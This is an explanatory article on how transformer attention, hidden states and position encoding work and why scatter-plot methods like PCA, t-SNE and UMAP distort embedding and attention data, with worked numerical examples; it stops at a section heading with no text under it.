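# Visualising a transformer's internal representations, compared with visualising a single embedding space

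## Vectors, layers and attention in a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a sentence. It represents each item as a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer, so that each list comes to depend on the items around it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and today's large language models are based on it. Visualising a transformer's internal representations means drawing these lists or the relations between them.

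A word-embedding table is older than a transformer and simpler to draw. It holds one fixed list of numbers per word, and a scatter plot can show each word as a point, with similar words close together. A transformer uses a table like this only at its input. After that, a word's numbers change from layer to layer and depend on the surrounding sentence.

### Tokens and vectors

Transformers operate on tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. A less common name such as "Ralph" may be one token when a space comes before it and two tokens, "R" and "alph", when there is no space. In a transformer for images, the tokens are square patches of pixels.

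A vector is a list of numbers, and its dimension is how many numbers it has. A vector with two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. The dot product of two vectors multiplies the numbers in matching places and adds the results, so (1, 2) · (0, 2) = 1×0 + 2×2 = 4. Cosine similarity is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths, which in this example is 4 / (√5 × 2) ≈ 0.89. Cosine similarity ranges from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (same direction) and ignores length, while the dot product scales with the length of each vector. People often compare word embeddings by cosine similarity, but attention uses the dot product.

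### The path of one token

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses a single notation to describe how a token passes through a model that predicts the next token. The summary below follows the token "sleep" in the text "black cats sleep".

The model first looks up each token's row in the embedding matrix, a table with one row per token in the vocabulary. In the original transformer, each row had 512 numbers and the vocabulary had about 37,000 tokens. Each token's row is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that the model keeps at each position in the text.

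Each layer then adds to the sum twice:

x′ = x + attention output

x″ = x′ + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other positions. The feed-forward part works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer one (2,048 numbers in the original transformer), applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative numbers to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to 512 numbers. The numbers in the longer vector after the nonlinear function are the neurons. Modern models also rescale the vector before each of the two parts, but this matters little for what follows.

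After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one number (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1.

A hidden state is the vector at one position after a given layer. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so it produces 96,000 hidden states for a text of 1,000 tokens.

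*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that every layer "reads" from and "writes" to. A layer reads by multiplying the stream's vector by a matrix, and writes by adding its output to the stream. The final vector is therefore exactly the embedding plus the contribution of every attention head and every feed-forward layer. Ferrando and colleagues use this to split a prediction into one share per component.

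Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It goes straight from embedding to unembedding, and the best it can do is learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Without attention, it can't use anything earlier in the text.

### One attention step

An attention layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel, eight per layer in the original transformer. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses the sentence "The brown capybara is sleeping now" to explain why several heads are useful. One head can track the relation between the adjective "brown" and the noun "capybara", while another tracks the relation between the subject "capybara" and the verb "is".

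Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, and so obtains three shorter vectors:

- the query, which stands for what this position is looking for;
- the key, which stands for what this position offers for matching;
- the value, which is what this position passes on if another one attends to it.

With q for a query, k for a key and d for their dimension (often 64 or 128), the head computes:

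score = q · k / √d

weight = softmax of the scores

head output = (sum of weight × value) × output matrix

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. Vaswani and colleagues note that if the components of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. Without the division, a typical score with 64 dimensions would be about 8 in magnitude, and softmax would put almost all the weight on one token, so training would hardly progress.

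Now the numbers. Let a head have two dimensions, and let "sleep" have the query (1, 2). The keys and values below are invented.

| Token | Key | Value | q · k | Score (÷ √2) | e^score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| black | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.09 |
| cats | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 16.92 | 0.73 |
| sleep | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.18 |

The numbers in the sixth column add up to 23.06, and each weight is its share of that total. The weighted sum of the values is

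0.09 × (1, 0) + 0.73 × (0, 1) + 0.18 × (1, 1) = (0.27, 0.91).

Suppose that the output matrix turns any vector (a, b) into (2b, a). The head output is then (1.82, 0.27), and the model adds it to the residual stream at "sleep". If the stream held (1, 1) there before, it now holds (2.82, 1.27). (In a real model the output matrix also stretches the short vector back to the full width of the stream.)

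The keys of "cats" and "sleep" point in the same direction, so both have a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the query. Their attention weights differ, at 0.73 and 0.18, because one key is twice as long as the other.

The positions a head can attend to depend on the model. GPT-2, a language model that predicts the next token, attends only to the current position and earlier ones. BERT, a text encoder, and ViT, which treats image patches as tokens, attend in both directions. Yeh and colleagues studied all three models.

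### Where to attend and what to write

The calculation above has two halves, and Elhage and colleagues gave each a name. The query and key matrices always occur together, as one product, and so do the value and output matrices:

score between positions i and j = xᵢ × (W_Q W_Kᵀ) × xⱼᵀ / √d

what position j contributes = weight × xⱼ × (W_V W_O)

The first product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The second, the OV circuit, determines what the head writes as a result. Either can change without changing the other. Doubling the value of "cats" in the table changes the output but not the attention weights. Changing the keys changes those weights, but not what "cats" contributes per unit of weight.

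To show this separation, Elhage and colleagues propose a thought experiment for models made only of attention layers. The model is run once to record its attention weights, then run again with those weights frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so each token's contribution adds to the rest. All of the model's nonlinearity therefore comes from computing the attention weights.

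Within the QK half, though, the tokens affect one another's weights, because the weights have to add up to 1. If "black" had the same key as "cats", (0, 2), the weight of "cats" would fall from 0.73 to 0.45 even though nothing about "cats" had changed. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this dependence in a footnote. Each weight therefore depends on the whole line of text, not only on two words.

### Position

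The computation described so far does not depend on word order. Swapping the rows for "black" and "cats" in the table leaves the head output at "sleep" unchanged. A transformer therefore needs position information from another source.

Vaswani and colleagues added a vector to each embedding to mark its position in the sequence. They built these vectors from sine and cosine waves of different lengths, so that every position had its own pattern. Learned position vectors gave them nearly identical results, and GPT-2 uses learned ones.

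Many later models instead use rotary encoding, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of modern transformers for language, vision and 3D data. Each head splits its queries and keys into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle equal to the token's position times a fixed step. This adds nothing to the embeddings and doesn't change the arrow's length. When the model rotates both a query and a key, the rotations affect their dot product only through the difference between the two angles, which depends on the distance between the two positions.

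For the query (1, 2) and the key (0, 2) from the example, suppose the step is a quarter turn per position, which is far larger than the steps in a real model.

| Query position | Key position | Turned query | Turned key | q · k |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | (2, −1) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| 8 | 7 | (1, 2) | (2, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | (2, −1) | (−2, 0) | −4 |

Positions 3 and 2 give the same result as positions 8 and 7, since both are one step apart. At a distance of four, the arrows would complete a full turn and the product would be 4 again. Real heads have many pairs of coordinates that turn at different rates, so the total does not repeat so soon. With the rates that Su and colleagues chose, the fastest pair in a 64-dimensional head takes about 6 positions to complete a turn, and the slowest takes about 47,000.

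In GPT-2, a position vector is part of the hidden state from the start, so a map of hidden states can show it. LLaMa models have no position vector to show because they use rotary encoding, in which position enters through the relation between a query and a key, as ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* explains.

### Features and how vectors hold them

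The individual numbers in a hidden state rarely mean anything one could name, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in a vector space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen", as though one direction represented gender and another royalty. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to find, and offer several working definitions.

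A pixel on a screen serves as an everyday example for the other terms. It has three lamps: red, green and blue.

- In a distributed representation, a feature is spread over several units, and each unit takes part in several features. Yellow has no lamp of its own. The pixel shows it by lighting red and green together.
- A unit is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The red lamp comes on for yellow, for orange and for purple, so that a lit red lamp does not tell anyone which colour the pixel shows.
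- Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Three lamps serve for dozens of named colours. This works as long as the pixel shows one of them at a time: yellow and blue together come out as white.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse (rarely present), it stored more than two, which is called superposition. Their directions were no longer at right angles, so they interfered with each other somewhat. A space with hundreds of dimensions has room for a great many directions that are almost at right angles, so a large model could store far more features than it has dimensions with little interference. It is a hypothesis that large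 models do this. The small networks show that superposition can happen, but Elhage, Hume and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues against equating polysemantic units with superposition, which is only one possible cause of them. For example, two neurons can represent two features along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons then respond to both features, but this is not superposition, because there are no more features than dimensions and a change of axes separates the features perfectly.

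### What counts as visualising

A computer can print all the arithmetic described above, but visualising here means making a drawing from which a person can read a true statement about the model. A bar chart of the three weights in the worked example shows that, at "sleep", this head puts 73% of its weight on "cats". It does not show that the model's prediction depends mostly on "cats", because the prediction also depends on the values, the output matrix and every other head and layer, which the chart leaves out.

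## How a single embedding space is drawn

A word-embedding table suits a scatter plot because it gives each word one fixed vector, which can be drawn as a single point labelled with the word. "Bank" has the same vector whether the text is about rivers or loans, so it can be drawn without first choosing a sentence. A single symmetric measure, such as cosine similarity, can compare any pair of words. Each vector has several hundred numbers that must be reduced to two for plotting, and this step causes most of the problems with embedding maps.

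The best-known table of this kind came from word2vec, which Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published in 2013. Their method trains a small network to predict a word from the words around it, or the other way round, and then keeps only the table of vectors. Words that occur in similar company end up with similar vectors. According to ICLR Blogposts, the arithmetic with "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" was the first evidence that relations of meaning and grammar can be linear patterns in such a space. In a drawing, an analogy like this should show up as a parallelogram: the arrow from "man" to "woman" runs parallel to the arrow from "king" to "queen". (The test is a little generous. The search for the nearest word leaves out the three input words, and without that rule the answer would often be "king" again.)

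Google's Embedding Projector, released in 2016, displays such tables in a web browser. It shows the vectors as a cloud of points in two or three dimensions, which the user can rotate and search. Clicking on a word brings up a list of its nearest neighbours. The tool computes that list from the full vectors, so errors in the picture don't affect it.

Collections have since grown much larger. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) note that current software can lay out tens of millions of items. A browser can't easily hold that many at once, so viewers such as DeepScatter load points on demand. Other tools let the user lasso a group of points and compute a new map of that group alone, which shows finer structure.

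### Why a plane is too small

Three equally dissimilar words, each at distance 1 from the other two, fit on a plane as the corners of an equilateral triangle. A fourth word at distance 1 from all three does not fit, because the only point on the plane equally far from the three corners is the triangle's centre, which is 0.58 from each. A third dimension makes room for the fourth word, and each further dimension makes room for one more. A plane therefore holds at most 3 mutually equidistant points, while a 768-dimensional space holds up to 769.

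One way to check the larger number is to take the 769 vectors with a single 1 and 768 zeros. Any two differ in two places, so they are √2 apart. The numbers in each vector add up to 1, so all the vectors lie in a flat 768-dimensional slice of the 769-dimensional space.

If four points are all the same distance from each other, the least distorted way to draw them on a flat page is as a square, with four pairs at distance 1 and the two diagonal pairs at 1.41. The distortion is much greater for 769 such points. Even if they are packed as tightly as possible, with no two closer than 1, the farthest pair is at least 28 apart.

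High-dimensional points tend towards being equidistant, though real embeddings aren't exactly so. If every coordinate is an independent random number from a normal distribution with variance 1, two points are about 39 apart in 768 dimensions, give or take 1, and about 1.8 apart in two dimensions, give or take 0.9. Word vectors are not random, so this is only a rough guide.

*The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) states that keeping all distances among 10,000 cells to within 20% would need at least 1,842 dimensions. This equals 8 ln n / ε², with n = 10,000 and ε = 0.2, a common form of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma gives a number of dimensions that is enough for any dataset, so "at least" is too strong for a particular one (10,000 points that lie on a plane need only two). Still, a drawing has only two dimensions, far fewer than 1,842, and every drawing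 method has to choose which relations to give up.

### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps as much of the overall spread as a flat projection can. It works as follows:

1. Subtract the average vector from every vector.
2. Find the direction along which the points vary most. This is the first principal component.
3. Find the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most. This is the second.
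4. Plot each point at its dot products with the two directions.

PCA can draw distinct points in the same place when it reduces three dimensions to two. This happens with the six points (3, 0, 0), (−3, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0), (0, −2, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). Their average is zero, and the squares of their coordinates add up to 18 along the first axis, 8 along the second and 2 along the third. PCA therefore keeps the first two axes, which hold 26/28, or 93%, of the variance. The last two points are 2 apart in the original space, but both land at (0, 0) in the plot.

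PCA has no neighbourhood setting to tune and gives the same picture each time, apart from possible mirror images. It is also linear, so parallel arrows stay parallel and the drawing preserves analogies from the embedding table. PCA is therefore the natural choice for showing king-and-queen parallelograms. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple linear projections such as PCA much more often than the newer methods.

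PCA's weakness is that two directions may hold very little of the variance. De Bodt's group tried it on 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each a 768-dimensional vector from a language model. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance, and the plot was a fuzzy cloud without useful structure. For a set of mouse brain cells, which the researchers had already reduced to 50 dimensions, the first two components held 49.1%, and the plot showed the main classes of cells clearly. The percentage belongs on the axes of any PCA plot, so that readers can see how much of the variance is missing.

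### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE) in 2008. It gives up on reproducing distances in general and concentrates on keeping neighbours together. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, set out the calculation in full. With x for the original vectors, y for the points on the page and n for their number:

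p(j|i) = exp(−|xⱼ − xᵢ|² / 2σᵢ²) / (sum of the same expression over all points other than i)

pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n

qᵢⱼ = [1 / (1 + |yᵢ − yⱼ|²)] / (sum of the bracket over all pairs)

minimise: Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

For each point, the algorithm divides one unit of "neighbourliness" among all the others, giving nearly all of it to the closest. It records these shares in one table and computes a second table, q, from the points' positions in the drawing. Starting from some layout, it moves the drawn points in small steps until the two tables match as closely as it can make them.

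Suppose a point has only three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The exponentials are 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011, so the shares are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The main setting, perplexity, is roughly the number of neighbours that count. Here it is 1.7, because the nearest point has most of the share and the next has most of the rest. In practice the user sets the perplexity, typically between 5 and 50, and the algorithm finds the σ for each point that produces it. A point in a crowded region gets a small σ and a point in an empty region gets a large one.

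The sum penalises some mistakes more than others. Drawing close neighbours far apart, with p = 0.1 and q = 0.01, adds 0.23 to the sum. Drawing distant points close together, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.1, adds −0.02. The sum discourages this second mistake only indirectly, because all the q values must add up to 1, so giving too much to one pair leaves less for the real neighbours.

The formula for q falls off more slowly with distance than the one for p, so moderately distant points can be placed quite far apart on the page. This reduces the crowding that would otherwise occur in two dimensions.

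The process can usually settle on more than one layout, where no small step improves the match, so the result depends on the starting positions. It also depends on when the process stops. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, show clusters pinched almost to a line or a point because the process had not settled. They also ran t-SNE five times on points along a knotted loop. With perplexity 2, two runs gave a circle and the other three broke the loop in different ways. With perplexity 50, all five runs looked the same.

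### UMAP

Uniform manifold approximation and projection (UMAP), which Leland McInnes and colleagues published in 2018, first connects each point to its nearest neighbours and gives each connection a strength. It then chooses a starting layout and moves the points. Connected points attract each other, and points in general repel each other. The picture is the layout in which these forces roughly balance.

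t-SNE can be described in the same way, and de Bodt and colleagues place the two methods on one scale from weak to strong attraction. UMAP attracts more strongly, so its clusters are tighter. Other differences in the formulas turn out to matter little. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, both methods produced clusters with recognisable topics, such as video games or mathematics. UMAP separated the large groups more clearly, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries within a region of paragraphs about countries.

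Two settings shape a UMAP plot. The number of neighbours works much like perplexity, in that a small number favours fine detail and a large number favours broader structure. The minimum distance controls how tightly points can sit together, so changing it alters how compact a cluster looks even when the data stay the same.

ICLR Blogposts chose UMAP over t-SNE on the grounds that UMAP preserves global relationships better. That may be true in some cases, but de Bodt and colleagues warn that in both kinds of plot the distance between two clusters does not indicate their distance in the original space. They recommend leaving out the axis ticks so that readers don't try to measure it.

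### Counting the neighbours that survive

Neighbourhood preservation, or k-nearest-neighbour recall, is a simple measure of a projection's quality. It is the fraction of a word's 10 nearest neighbours in the original table that are also among its 10 nearest on the page, averaged over all words. If 4 of the 10 are in both lists on average, the recall is 40%. A random layout of 10,000 words would score about 0.1%.

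Recall says nothing about the large-scale layout. For that, one can take pairs of points and correlate their original distances with their distances on the page. De Bodt's team computed both measures on four datasets: the Wikipedia texts, two sets of cells and a set of human genomes. t-SNE had the best neighbour recall, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, an older method that is designed to reproduce all distances, had the best distance correlation. No method won on both. (On the texts, multidimensional scaling gave an even less useful picture than PCA, since the distances it set out to reproduce were all rather similar.)

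Biologists have argued over these measures because maps of single cells are a standard figure in their papers. Each cell is a vector of gene activity, so a table of cells has the same form as a table of words. Chari and Pachter tested t-SNE and UMAP maps of several such tables and found heavy distortion. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours before and after projection using the Jaccard distance, which is the share of all cells on either list that are not on both. The distance averaged above 0.7, which means that fewer than half of the neighbours stayed the same on average. They also ranked the cell types by closeness to one another, and the rankings in the maps correlated with the original ones at 0.4 or less. In groups of equidistant or neighbouring cells, the ratio of the largest distance to the smallest rose 4- to 200-fold.

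To argue that t-SNE and UMAP layouts are arbitrary, Chari and Pachter trained a neural network to arrange cells in the outline of an elephant. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within them about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, repeated the elephant test and got the same result. They objected that both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP don't set out to keep. When they measured neighbourhoods instead, the difference was large:

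| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | PCA and elephant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neighbours on the page that are of the same cell type | above 90% | below 62% |
| Original 10 nearest neighbours that survive | above 15% | below 5% |

The original studies had found their cell types by clustering, which might have favoured methods that draw clusters. Lause and colleagues therefore also simulated a dataset with known types, and got the same result.

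The two papers disagree less about the data than their titles suggest. Recall in the reply was below 40% for every method, consistent with Chari and Pachter's finding that most neighbours are lost. The reply adds that the replacements tend to be of the right kind. On a word map, the points around "sparrow" would probably be birds, but not necessarily the birds closest to it in the table. The elephant argument therefore fails to show that the layouts are arbitrary. The findings about distances stand, and Lause and colleagues accept that two-dimensional maps distort distances and should not be used for further calculations. They still recommend the maps for forming hypotheses, which Chari and Pachter call counter-productive. Even Irizarry (2024), in *Biologists, stop putting UMAP plots in your papers*, calls UMAP a powerful tool for exploration.

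### Clusters, gaps and outliers

Cluster sizes and the distances between clusters in a t-SNE map are not reliable guides to the original data. Wattenberg and his co-authors ran t-SNE on two groups of points, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the map showed them at about the same size because σ adapts to the local density. They then tried three groups of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well, but lower values made the groups look equidistant. With 200 points per group, none of the perplexities they tried showed the spacing correctly.

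A plot can also show clusters that aren't in the data. In the same article, 500 points of random noise in 100 dimensions formed distinct clumps at a perplexity of 2, which is unusually low. The clumps disappeared at a perplexity of 30. But someone who tries several settings and keeps the most striking picture could easily choose the one with clumps.

Bergam and colleagues prove something more general: a t-SNE plot cannot reveal how strongly the data are clustered. The reason is visible in the formula for p. If one adds the same constant to every squared distance, the numerator and the denominator shrink by the same factor and the shares don't change. Adding 100 to each squared distance in the earlier example gives this:

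| Neighbour | Original distance | Distance after the shift | Share in both cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 10.05 | 0.81 |
| B | 2 | 10.20 | 0.18 |
| C | 3 | 10.44 | 0.01 |

In the original data, C is three times as far away as A. After the shift, it is 4% farther away than A. t-SNE receives the same shares in both cases, so its possible layouts are the same. The same kind of shift can turn any clustered dataset into an impostor whose points are all almost the same distance apart but whose map looks just as clustered. Bergam and colleagues did this with real measurements of 2,638 cells, and the two maps were hard to tell apart. The shift may change the layouts available to UMAP, but UMAP's maps of the two datasets also looked much alike.

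This property can also be useful, because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, and a method that ignores such a constant can find groups that the noise would otherwise hide. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this possible benefit. It probably explains much of why t-SNE found topics in the Wikipedia vectors where multidimensional scaling found none. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, prove that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. However, a clustered picture can also come from data with weak clusters or, at a bad setting, with none.

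t-SNE represents outliers less well, because the neighbour weights it gives each point must sum to one, however remote the point is. It therefore pulls even an outlier towards other points. Bergam and colleagues tested PCA and t-SNE on a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, including 50 fraudulent ones that were unlike the rest. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records separate, while t-SNE mixed them with the ordinary ones.

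Points in the middle of the data can make the groups in a t-SNE map less distinct. A transformer had turned 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into 1,024-dimensional vectors, and t-SNE drew the topics as groups. Bergam and colleagues then added 220 artificial points, chosen to be near neighbours of many articles. This halved the map's silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated the groups are. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not lower the score.

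These errors matter most when the picture seems to confirm something people already believe. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) cites a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States, which drew criticism for a UMAP plot coloured by self-reported race. The paper calls the plot's well-defined clusters an artefact of the method. De Bodt and colleagues explain that a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between the two, so the map makes populations look more separate than they are.

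Running the method several times is a partial safeguard. If clusters or outliers change from run to run, readers know not to trust them, and the 2026 paper argues for showing this variation. But it also reports datasets on which the projection is extremely stable while fitting noise, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that a pattern is real.

Such warnings have been around for a decade, with limited effect. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 papers and describes misuse as increasingly common, particularly using these maps to study relations between clusters. The journal version (Jeon and colleagues, 2026) shows that two less familiar methods, densMAP and UMATO, preserve distances better on a dataset that was already two-dimensional.

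Any apparent pattern in a map of a word-embedding table is easy to check, since the original vectors are still available. If two groups of words look separate, one can compare the cosine similarities within and between the groups in the full space. If "sparrow" sits beside "finch" on the map, one can look up whether "finch" is among the nearest neighbours of "sparrow" in the table.

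## Why one picture cannot hold a transformer's interior

A transformer's interior has no single table of vectors that readers could check a map against. It contains several kinds of vector, and the distances between some of them depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. An attention head also works on pairs of positions, which a map of single points does not show.

### The number of vectors and weights

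GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads. Its embedding table has 50,257 vectors, which stay the same whatever the model reads. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the model also computes:

| What | Calculation | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden states, including the starting vectors | 13 × 1,000 | 13,000 |
| Queries, keys and values | 3 × 144 × 1,000 | 432,000 |
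| Attention weights | 144 × 500,500 | about 72 million |

The first token can attend only to itself, the second to two positions and the last to all 1,000, which makes 500,500 weights per head. At one pixel per weight, the 72 million weights would fill almost nine 4K screens. A text half as long has half as many vectors and a quarter as many weights. Each new text produces new vectors and weights.

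Many models have more heads than this. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced an online collection of more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models, an average of almost 1,000 per model.

Current software can lay out tens of millions of points, so these numbers alone would not rule out a scatter plot. But the points in a scatter plot need a common space, and in GPT-2 small a hidden state has 768 numbers while a query, key or value has 64. An attention weight is a single number for a pair of positions, not a point.

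### Distances between queries and keys

Even within one head, where queries and keys both have 64 numbers, the distance between them is partly arbitrary. Let A be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, A⁻¹, undoes its effect. Replace every query q by Aᵀq and every key k by A⁻¹k. All the dot products stay the same, because the two changes cancel:

(Aᵀq) · (A⁻¹k) = qᵀ A A⁻¹ k = q · k

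If A multiplies the first coordinate of a two-dimensional head by 0.25 and leaves the second unchanged, then A⁻¹ multiplies the first coordinate by 4.

| | Original | After the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query | (1, 1) | (0.25, 1) |
| Key 1 | (1, 0.2) | (4, 0.2) |
| Key 2 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| Dot product with key 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Dot product with key 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Distance to key 1 | 0.80 | 3.83 |
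| Distance to key 2 | 1.12 | 0.56 |
| Cosine similarity to key 1 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Cosine similarity to key 2 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Key 1 gets more attention in both versions. In the original coordinates it is also nearer to the query, but after the change of coordinates key 2 is much nearer. Cosine similarity switches in the same way. As *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out, equal scores mean equal attention weights and equal outputs from then on, so no text could reveal which version of the head a model contains.

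In GPT-2 small, A has 64 × 64 = 4,096 free numbers per head, while the head's query and key matrices have 98,304 weights between them, so one in 24 of those weights is redundant. Morrow (2026) derives the general formula for this fraction, 1/(2H) for a layer with H heads, in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*.

Training favours some coordinates over others. For example, weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours coordinates in which a head's query and key matrices are similar in size. However, in Morrow's small training runs, some updates moved the weights partly along directions that do not affect the output. Such an update can change a map of queries and keys without changing the model's behaviour.

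Settling the coordinates would still not make distance a good guide to attention. The squared distance between a query and a key is

|q − k|² = |q|² + |k|² − 2 q · k

For a given query, the nearest key has the highest dot product if all the keys have the same length. Otherwise a long key can be far away and still get the most attention. Yeh and colleagues reduce this mismatch between distance and attention by shifting and rescaling the vectors before plotting them, in ways that leave the attention weights unchanged.

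Rotary encoding, which rotates pairs of coordinates according to a token's position, leaves much less freedom in choosing A. The rotation comes between the query and the key, so A and A⁻¹ cancel only if applying A before the rotation gives the same result as applying it after. According to *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026), A can then only rotate each pair and scale both of its coordinates by the same factor. For a head with 64 dimensions, this leaves 32 angles and 32 scales, or 64 free numbers instead of 4,096. The main result of *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) is that attention with rotary encoding has no other symmetries except reordering the heads and changing the coordinates of the values.

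The worked example fails if its two coordinates form one rotary pair, because A scales them differently. If they belong to different pairs, the example still works, and key 2 ends up nearer. The simplest change multiplies every query by some number and divides every key by the same number. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that this is compatible with rotary encoding. This rescaling changes distances but not cosine similarities.

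Values have the same problem. Doubling all of a head's values and halving its output matrix leaves the head's output unchanged. Rotary encoding does not restrict this freedom, because it does not act on values. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method for storing models in fewer bits, uses the freedom by rotating the values and the output matrix so that the rotations cancel.

A map can compare hidden states from different layers in one space, because every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. A change of coordinates there would have to apply to all the layers at once, and it could not stretch the vectors, because the rescaling step before each attention and feed-forward part depends on their length. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) treats hidden states as fixed up to a rotation or reflection, which preserves their lengths, distances and cosine similarities. But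 each head has its own query-key space, and the first coordinate of a query in one head is unrelated to the first coordinate in another, so a map that pooled the queries of all 144 heads would show meaningless distances.

### The combined query-key matrix

One reply is that nobody needs to look at queries and keys separately. They affect the scores only through the product W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, called the QK circuit, and A cancels out of that product. W_QK applies directly to hidden states, which share one space throughout the model.

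This solves the coordinate problem and allows some comparisons that queries and keys do not. In *Reframing Attention*, a set of unfinished notes, McCormick multiplies a word's vector by W_QK to get another full-width vector, which can be compared with the embeddings of ordinary words. In one head in the first layer of BERT, the result for "happy" is closest to "make", "making", "made", "makes" and "people". McCormick interprets these as the words that the head would attend to most when processing "happy". It isn't obvious why the head would attend to these words, so even a well-defined vector can be hard to interpret.

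Attention scores computed with W_QK also cannot be treated as distances, because the score from one token to another usually differs from the score in the opposite direction. For example, if W_QK has the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), the score from (1, 0) to (0, 1) is 1 before scaling, while the score from (0, 1) to (1, 0) is 0. Distances in a plot with one point per token cannot show this difference, because they are the same in both directions.

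Two different W_QK matrices can still produce identical attention weights, because softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores of one query. For example, if one coordinate of the residual stream has the same value at every position, the keys' contribution through that coordinate shifts all of a query's scores equally and does not change the attention weights. Bento acknowledges this problem but expects weight decay to keep such useless components small.

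With rotary encoding, W_QK is different for every distance between two positions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. They measured how strongly each query part interacts with each key part at each distance. Some pairs interacted in much the same way at all distances. Another pair strongly raised the attention scores of nearby tokens but had a weak or even negative effect on tokens farther back, a change that a chart of W_QK at a single distance would miss.

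Bento condenses this variation into one number per head, ρ. It is the squared size of the change in W_QK from distance zero, divided by the squared size of W_QK at distance zero, and averaged over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A head with ρ = 0 gives the same scores at all the sampled distances. Bento computed ρ for four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and compared it with each head's tendency to act as an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copies what followed it. The rank correlation was between −0.55 and −0.74, so heads whose scores depend less on position tend to be induction heads.

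Researchers can calculate ρ from the weights without running the model, and its value does not depend on the choice of coordinates. However, it measures what a head could do rather than what it does on a given input. It is also a rough filter, because the ten strongest induction heads in the largest model were scattered within the lowest 30% of ρ values.

### Why heads are harder to draw than neurons

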